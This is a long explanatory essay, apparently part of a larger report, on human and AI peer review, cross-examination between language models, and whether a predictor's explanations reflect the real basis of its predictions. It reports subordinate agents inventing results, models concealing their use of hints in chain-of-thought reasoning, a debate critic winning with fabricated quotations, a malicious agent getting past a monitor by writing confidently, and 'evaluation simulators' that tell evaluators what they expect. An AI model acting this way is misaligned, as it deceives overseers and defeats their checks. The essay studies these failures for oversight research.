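In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and two co-authors took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none, according to Smith's editorial *Peer review* (1997) in the same journal. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference to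 the number of weaknesses they found.

A larger trial gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a study assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

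Training reviewers helped only a little. In the same trial, first described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), some reviewers attended a workshop and others took a self-taught course. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones found 2.7, though Cochrane has low confidence in this difference. The benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing.

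With detection rates this low, a favourable review is weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of containing one major error, and a reviewer finds 29% of such errors and never raises a false alarm. If she reports no error, the chance that the paper is sound rises only from 50% to 58%.

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. Three reviewers working independently would together find 64% of the errors if all errors were equally easy to see. But suppose 60% of reviewers notice each of three errors, and only 13% notice each of the other six. One reviewer still finds 29% on average, but three together find only 54%, because they mostly find the same errors.

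Reviewers also seem to look harder when a result disappoints them. Emerson and co-authors gave reviewers a fabricated manuscript in two versions, one with positive results and one that found no effect. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and gave the methods of the positive version higher scores, although the methods sections were identical. An engineer who hopes her bridge can stay open might likewise question a prediction of closure more closely than a reassuring one.

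### What reviewers can't check

The untrained *BMJ* reviewers spent an average of about 109 minutes on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. That is far too little time to repeat a study or rerun its analysis, and reviewers often don't have the data they would need. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Smith lists fraud among the things peer review can't detect, and invented data can indeed look normal in a manuscript.

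Reviewers' verdicts are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Both figures can be true because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 24, then each has rejected 12 of the 24 papers the other accepted.

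A predictor that answers unlimited follow-up questions would remove some of these limits. A journal reviewer who wants to know whether a result holds without one hospital's patients has to ask the authors and wait. The engineer can take the inspector's report out of the context, ask for the probability of closure again and get the answer in seconds. She can also ask the same question in five ways and compare the answers.

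However, she still has limited time to read the answers and has to think of the right questions. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study, and more answers don't help a reviewer who never thinks to ask about the context.

### One language model cross-examines another

An AI reviewer could ask far more questions than a person has time for, but early AI reviewers at OpenAI wrote criticisms instead. In 2022, Saunders and co-authors trained language models to criticise summaries of texts, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. CriticGPT, from 2024, criticised computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these than it did alone.

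*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a deep dive by having one language model, the examiner, question another, the examinee. Neither model could look anything up.

1. The examinee answers a question with a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera".
2. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it, such as who the wife of Zeus is and whether there are other gods of marriage.
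3. The examinee answers them one at a time.
4. The examiner reads the answers and says whether it has follow-up questions. If it has, the examinee answers those too, for at most five turns.
5. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, as happened in 9% to 15% of cases, the claim counts as rejected.

In this example, the examinee answered that Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and Hera is the goddess. The examiner detected the contradiction and rejected the claim.

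The method worked well for the models of the time. In one test, ChatGPT played both roles and got 46% of 1,000 questions right. The researchers cross-examined each claim three times and took the majority verdict. This caught 84% of the false claims, and 87% of the rejected claims were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught 36% of the false claims. By these figures, cross-examination would cut the share of false claims among those a user accepts from 54% to about 18%, but it would also reject about 15% of the true ones.

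Cohen and colleagues' tables suggest that repeating the examination raised scores more than asking follow-up questions did, although the paper stresses the follow-ups. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were justified. When GPT-3 examined itself or ChatGPT examined Llama, one examination with follow-ups scored only 0.2 to 3.9 points more than the version without them. A majority vote over three examinations added another 3.3 to 9.5 points. The version without follow-ups was presumably a single examination, since the three examinations differed only in their follow-up questions. A user with time for twenty questions may therefore do better to start over several times than to pursue one line of questioning to the end.

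The method fails when the examinee's mistakes agree with each other. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given false answers to the examiner's questions. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six) and said eight again when the examiner asked for the number.

The examiner also caught most claims that the examinee had made up on request, such as that a Scottish village is the highest in France. With ChatGPT in both roles, a single examination caught 84% to 98% of them. But the examinee was apparently not told to defend these claims under questioning, so the result is weak evidence that an examiner would catch a system that lies consistently.

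### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Researchers have since tested AI systems on whole papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. This is about twice the share that *BMJ* reviewers found, but the comparison is loose because the planted mistakes included wrong cross-references, which are quite different from a badly designed medical trial. In the earlier example, where the paper has an even chance of containing one error, if a reviewer who catches 60% of errors reports none, the chance that the paper is sound rises to 71%.

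The same checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. People examined every flag and confirmed 263 (83%), but they considered only 86 of the mistakes substantive. A reader would therefore have to check almost four flags for each substantive mistake.

False alarms are easier to measure on papers without planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI systems 15 such papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and a panel judged which flags were clearly false. Clearly false flags made up less than 9% of each system's flags in astrophysics for all but two systems, and less than 10% in machine learning for six of nine.

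GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on the 15 machine learning papers, of which 12 (9%) were clearly false, which is still nearly one per paper. With a more structured prompt it raised 69, of which 9 (13%) were false. The rate rose even though there were fewer false flags, because the new prompt had mainly removed valid flags about general issues.

Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. The panel judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. Yet the checker in *To Err Is Human* found 67% of the planted mathematical mistakes, a higher share than for any other kind. AI reviewers may therefore be fairly good at noticing mathematical errors but also prone to reporting ones that don't exist.

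Some benchmarks overcount false alarms. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) uses 83 papers with 91 known errors and counts any flag that doesn't match one of these as false, even if it points to a real error nobody had listed. Having people check each flag, as in *To Err Is Human*, avoids this problem but takes much more work.

#### Errors of omission

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test of AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten papers. All the systems struggled to notice when something necessary was missing. The study didn't measure false alarms. Nobody knows how well the planted errors, in this study or the other trials that used them, represent errors that occur naturally in papers.

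This weakness matters for explanations too, since a deep dive could confirm all four reasons for the cold forecast without considering faster AI progress. Checklists may help because they list what should be present. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a tool that takes reviewers through a standard list of what a report of a medical trial must contain. Trained junior researchers who used it detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. Telling reviewers about a checklist seems not to be enough, since Cochrane found that reminder emails probably have little or no effect. A checklist for forecasts could ask for the base rate, the largest source of uncertainty and any development that would make the stated reasons irrelevant.

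#### Different reviewers notice different things

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers comment on largely different paragraphs. If a person finds 29% of errors, an AI finds 60%, and their misses are independent, together they find 72%. This estimate is rough, because reviewers may comment on different paragraphs due to different interests rather than different abilities.

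The same study tested OpenAIReview, a system that keeps a running summary as it goes through a paper. It found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a model that was simply asked for a review. It found hardly more of the errors in mathematical symbols (47% versus 46%), which a reviewer can often see without the rest of the paper. An AI that questions a long explanation would probably also benefit from keeping a summary, since contradictory claims may be many answers apart.

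### AI feedback on 20,000 reviews

AI can also advise human reviewers instead of replacing them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested this at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system of five language models checked it for vague criticism, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which they could ignore.

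For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. The 26.6% leaves out selected reviews that got no suggestions, mostly because they were already good. Even if none of those were revised, the share for all selected reviews would be 22%. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. All 100 came from reviewers who had followed most of the suggestions, so they don't represent all revisions.

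The trial shows that AI can make criticism clearer, but it did not test whether reviewers found more errors. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve points that reviewers had already made, not to add new ones. Papers in the feedback group were accepted slightly more often (32.3% against 30.8%), which could easily be chance. A similar system could still help the user of a predictor. If she asks, "Are you sure about the corrosion?", the system could suggest asking which measurements the estimate relies on and when someone last calibrated the sensors.

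### Researchers review AI agents' answers to their own questions

Reviewers usually know less about a study than the people who did it. Kirgis and colleagues removed much of this disadvantage by having AI agents investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking researchers from the original teams to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

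Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The second paper's reviewer called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no usable signal existed after trying a few without success.

AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it noted that one paper relied on hand-picked examples. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They mostly responded with caveats and narrower claims. When an outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents trusted its opinion too much and cited it in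 their final reports.

The AI reviews were also too mild, since most of them gave a "Weak Reject". Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer recognised their faults or would have rejected any paper.

Kirgis and colleagues then read the agents' logs, which revealed how the papers had gone wrong. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. The researchers identified five recurring failures:

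- poor judgement of what is good enough to publish,
- unimaginative responses to criticism,
- reluctance to abandon a failing approach,
- poor use of time and money,
- a tendency to lose track of instructions.

The logs also contained five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before the final draft.

A reviewer who saw only the finished papers could have criticised the weak experiments but could hardly have known how early the agents stopped looking for better ones. Similarly, a predictor's explanation gives the reasons the system kept but not the ones it considered and dropped. Users should therefore be able to ask what other reasons the system considered and why it dropped them, and to check the answers against a log.

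The study is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their interpretation. When they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures.

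### Choosing between a reviewer and a debater

Reviewers who gain little from finding errors can miss many of them, as the *BMJ* trials show. Debaters have more to gain, but the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues also learned to win with invented quotations. Developers could give an AI reviewer an intermediate incentive by planting errors in explanations, rewarding it for each error it finds and penalising it for each false alarm. If a correct flag earns one point and a false one loses three, the reviewer gains on average only from flags that are more than 75% likely to be correct. However, this would mainly train it to find the kinds of errors that the developers thought to plant.

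AI review is cheap to run, but the time people need to check the results is a larger burden. The system at ICLR took about a minute and 50 cents for each set of suggestions, and one of the tools in the study by Kirgis and colleagues cost $60 for a full review. GPT-5.5 raised almost nine flags per paper in its less structured version. If each took ten minutes to check, the total would be nearly an hour and a half, not much less than the *BMJ* reviewers spent on a whole review. In the doubly-efficient debate, the judge checks only one objection, which is much quicker. But a user who wants to repair an explanation, not just accept or reject it, may prefer the longer list.

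Debate and review can both miss a flaw that the critic doesn't recognise, and the risk grows if the predictor can try again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only those accepted. A predictor could similarly draft several explanations and show the one that passes review. Suppose a reviewer catches a flawed explanation 60% of the time. If the predictor submits five flawed explanations and the reviewer's misses are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. Users would need to know how many explanations the reviewer rejected before it accepted the one they see.

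## Whether the explanation is the real basis of the prediction

Debate and peer review test the claims a predictor makes. The main objection to relying on them is that all of those claims can hold up under questioning even when the predictor based its prediction on something else.

Suppose an engineer gives a predictor a file on her bridge. It contains an inspector's report of fast corrosion, some traffic counts and a note from the chief engineer saying he expects a closure. The predictor puts the probability of closure at 52% and gives fast corrosion as the reason. The corrosion is in fact fast, the stated probabilities are consistent with each other, and a skilled opponent finds nothing to attack. But the network may have learned that bridges tend to close when a senior person expects it, and it might have returned 52% even if the bridge had been in perfect condition. The explanation would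 then be true and coherent but not faithful, because the prediction wasn't based on corrosion.

This prediction may not hurt the engineer, since 52% could still be about right. But if another chief engineer worries too much about a later bridge, the predictor will repeat his mistake and cite whatever corrosion there is as its explanation.

Faithfulness matters little when the claims are enough to establish the conclusion. A proof's validity, for example, doesn't depend on how the mathematician found it. The reasons given for a forecast are rarely enough to establish it, as with the 7% for colds, so the reader depends on how the system weighed the evidence and needs to know what evidence it weighed.

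Whether the explanation is the real basis of the prediction matters most for safety when the predictor guards other AI systems. Suppose the predictor assigns a low probability of harm to an AI agent's proposed action and gives two true reasons: the action is reversible, and similar actions did no damage. If the low probability actually comes from the confident tone of the agent's proposal, a reviewer who confirms both reasons will trust the predictor, and a malicious agent can get a harmful action past it by writing confidently.

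### Changing one fact at a time

The engineer can test for this by editing the file and seeing whether the prediction changes. She starts a new session for each version so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

1. She submits the unchanged file several times, to learn how much the number varies by itself.
2. She changes something the explanation cites. For example, she replaces the inspector's report with one that found slow corrosion. The prediction should fall. If the predictor has said that a bridge without fast corrosion has a 10% chance of closing, it should fall most of the way to 10%.
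3. She restores the report and deletes something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the chief engineer's note. The prediction should stay about the same.

If deleting the chief engineer's note lowers the prediction from 52% to 25%, the explanation has left out a factor worth 27 percentage points. Using the note may have been reasonable, since the chief engineer probably knows the bridge well, but the explanation should have included it.

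If removing a piece of evidence doesn't change the prediction, the result is harder to interpret. When the file contains two reports of fast corrosion, removing one may change little because the other is sufficient, so the engineer would have to remove both. She also can't delete what the network learned in training. She can only test for a learned association by varying the case, for instance by describing the same bridge with a different owner.

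She could also ask the predictor which change to the file would alter its answer, and then make that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines whether such statements from ten models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families are minimal as well as faithful. Minimality matters because a statement like "I would answer differently if the bridge were new, unused and made of stone" is probably accurate but gives her almost no information.

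Another test changes the explanation but keeps the question the same. In the version that *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses, a model first answers a question with its own explanation as supporting text. It then edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, and answers the question again in a new session with the edited text. If it switches to the intended answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. This test seems too easy to pass, because a model that follows any text in its prompt will switch, whatever its first answer depended on.

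### What language models leave out

Most of the evidence on language models comes from adding a fact to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and co-authors, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

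In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

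Young extended the test to twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. The 498 questions covered 57 academic subjects and graduate-level science. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the hint. The table leaves out one hint, which only reordered the options.

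| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
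| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Sonnet's judgement, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints overall, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. In about one in ten of all runs with these hints, the hint apparently changed the answer but the chain of thought did not acknowledge it.

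These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgement is measured. The method in the last column accepted any chain of thought that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three AI models. A chain that mentions the professor but claims to have worked out the answer independently would pass the keyword search, but probably not a judge who asks whether the answer depended on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models by the keyword and panel method and seventh by Sonnet's judgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Sonnet as judge, almost twice the figure Anthropic reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

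Chance may also explain part of the low rate for the first hint. The study compares one run without the hint to one run with it, and a model sometimes changes its answer when irrelevant text appears in the prompt. If such changes produced the hinted answer in 3% of runs, they would account for about 180 of the 419 cases in which the model switched and didn't acknowledge the hint.

Users often see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, in 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the acknowledgement appeared only in the chain of thought 55.4% of the time and in neither place 11.8% of the time. Young suggests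 that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. A reviewer who is given a summary explanation should also ask for the chain of thought, because the summary is more like the final answer.

A model may also be less likely to acknowledge a hint when the hint helps. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A predictor that behaved like this would rarely mention a shortcut that usually works, and users might discover the shortcut only when it failed.

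All twelve models in the 2026 studies date from early 2026 or before, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current systems. The questions also had known answers, and none required a forecast.

### Getting a system to report what it knows

An AI system may also have information about the world that it doesn't report. In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a system to report what it knows, including about things its developers can't observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues state the problem mathematically and prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

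An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful. For a system with enough capability and information to identify the right answer, the honest answers are provably exactly the truthful ones. Developers might therefore hope to teach honesty by rewarding true answers.

This hope fails on questions that the developers can't check. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI trained on a human engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Suppose the engineer labels all the training code correctly. The AI could then score perfectly in training by learning to say either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. The two strategies give different answers only when the AI later sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to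 notice. An AI that has learned to say what the engineer would conclude is an "evaluation simulator", and it will call the flawed code correct even if it has detected the flaw.

The paper has two main results about such systems:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

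The second result holds because, in training, a reward for the truth and a reward for agreeing with the evaluator favour exactly the same behaviour. An AI that always aims for agreement therefore performs perfectly in training, and a training method that doesn't distinguish between perfect performers may produce it.

The result depends mostly on that last condition. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, for example simpler ones, and this might help or hinder honesty. If developers don't know which, the theorem shows that they can't be certain of getting an honest system. It doesn't show how likely they are to get a dishonest one, so "impossibility" in the title means only that there is no guarantee.

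The theorem also covers only training that depends on the system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could instead give feedback using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal activity. Some of the theorem's other assumptions make the problem easier than it really is, so dropping them would probably not help the developers. One is that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and another is that every question has a clear meaning to both.

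The system in the model gives only the most likely answer, while the Scientist AI's Predictor gives probabilities. This difference alone doesn't remove the problem, because a predictor could still report the probability that an evaluator would say yes. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. Ward, one of the co-authors, also co-authored the 2026 paper on the Scientist AI.

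### The Scientist AI's reply

In that paper, Bengio and colleagues respond to the problem as Christiano and co-authors posed it in 2021, and they do not discuss the theorem. They argue that the Scientist AI has to use the reasons it states. When it takes the slower route, it calculates the answer from the probabilities of its latent statements. Training adjusts the Predictor through the same statements, so the statements have to help it predict accurately. The training objective also penalises a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion.

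This is an advantage over a language model that writes its explanation separately. In the earlier bridge example, the system calculates the 52% from the probability of fast corrosion, so the answer has to change if the engineer shows that corrosion is slow.

But a reason can have little effect on the prediction without causing any inconsistency. Suppose the chance of closure is 54% if corrosion is fast and 49% if it isn't, instead of 80% and 10%. With a 60% probability of fast corrosion, the answer is still 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.52, and the trace can list the same statement with the same probability. Corrosion now makes a difference of only five points, and something unstated accounts for most of the 52%. The consistency constraints don't penalise this. The Explainer would have little reason to propose such an unhelpful statement, but that is a weaker safeguard than a penalty. The engineer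 can detect the problem by asking for both conditional probabilities, so the trace should always include them.

A conditional probability can also depend on grounds that the explanation doesn't state. The 80% may come directly from the network, and it could depend on the chief engineer's note. A deep dive into the 80% would produce further statements with their own probabilities, but the lowest level would again be direct answers from the network. The design therefore makes the final calculation faithful but doesn't show what its numbers depend on.

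#### Whether the theorem applies

Friedl and colleagues assume a training method that favors neither an honest system nor an evaluation simulator. The Scientist AI's objective should favor the honest system, because it can reach its minimum only if the Predictor's answers match the Bayesian posterior, including those about things nobody has observed. The objective compares the Predictor with the data and the prior, and no evaluator grades the answers.

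How well this works depends on the data. Suppose inspectors tend to miss corrosion under fresh paint. If the training data include girders that someone later stripped and measured, a Predictor that imitates inspectors will fit those measurements badly. Without such measurements, "corrosion is fast" and "an inspector would say that corrosion is fast" may explain the records about equally well, and the choice between them then depends on the prior. If the prior favours the factual reading, as Bengio and colleagues expect, and training gets close enough to the minimum, the theorem's condition doesn't hold. Their paper argues that both of these will happen, but doesn't prove either for a real system.

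#### Knowledge that can't be put into words

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their reply covers only knowledge the system can express in language. The network may contain other information that never appears in the Explainer's statements. They add that such hidden knowledge would not violate their standard of caution, which prohibits only unjustified confidence.

For example, a network might recognise a dangerous bridge from a pattern in its vibrations that no phrase describes. It might then answer 90% directly, but only 50% by the slower route through statements about corrosion and traffic. From this gap, the engineer could tell that the statements omit something or that one of the answers is wrong. But if the pattern also raises the conditional probabilities, both routes may give 90%, and she will see no gap.

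The worst case the paper considers is a network with hidden goals that gives coherent explanations and distorts only the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues argue that causing serious harm in this way would take many coordinated errors, and that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that makes them. They conclude that their safety argument doesn't require a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge. However, the argument doesn't cover uncoordinated mistakes, so it doesn't protect an engineer whose predictor has learned to copy her boss.

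### A debater that can run the test

If a debater could submit altered files to the predictor, the debater could attack what an explanation omits as well as what it claims. This would help because the engineer can't test every alteration. A file with 200 facts allows 200 deletions of one fact and 19,900 deletions of two. A debater that knows how predictors tend to go wrong could look for the most revealing deletion and show the judge only that one.

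The judge would then need only two predictions, one with the chief engineer's note and one without it, and wouldn't need to know anything about corrosion. Doubly-efficient debate divides the work in the same way.

The judge should rerun both versions instead of accepting the debater's figures. Suppose random variation typically changes the difference between two predictions by four points. If a debater tries 200 deletions that have no real effect and reports the largest difference, that difference will be about 12 points on average. A fresh comparison would usually give a much smaller number.

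The predictor could also commit in advance to a claim that the judge can check by measurement, for example that no single fact outside the explanation moves the prediction by more than five points. But ten omitted facts worth four points each would pass this test and could together move the prediction by 40 points, so the debater should be allowed to delete groups of facts. The defending side should be able to object to misleading deletions, such as removing a report's date when that makes the rest of the file ambiguous.

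Such a debater would probably be good at finding hidden influences within the file. It would have more trouble telling an honest predictor from an evaluation simulator, because both respond to an inspector's report and usually give the same answer. To tell them apart, it needs a case where the inspector was wrong, the predictor has enough information to find the right answer, and someone has since established what that answer is. A painted girder that a crew later cut open could be such a case. Nobody can supply one yet for the rate of colds in 2040.
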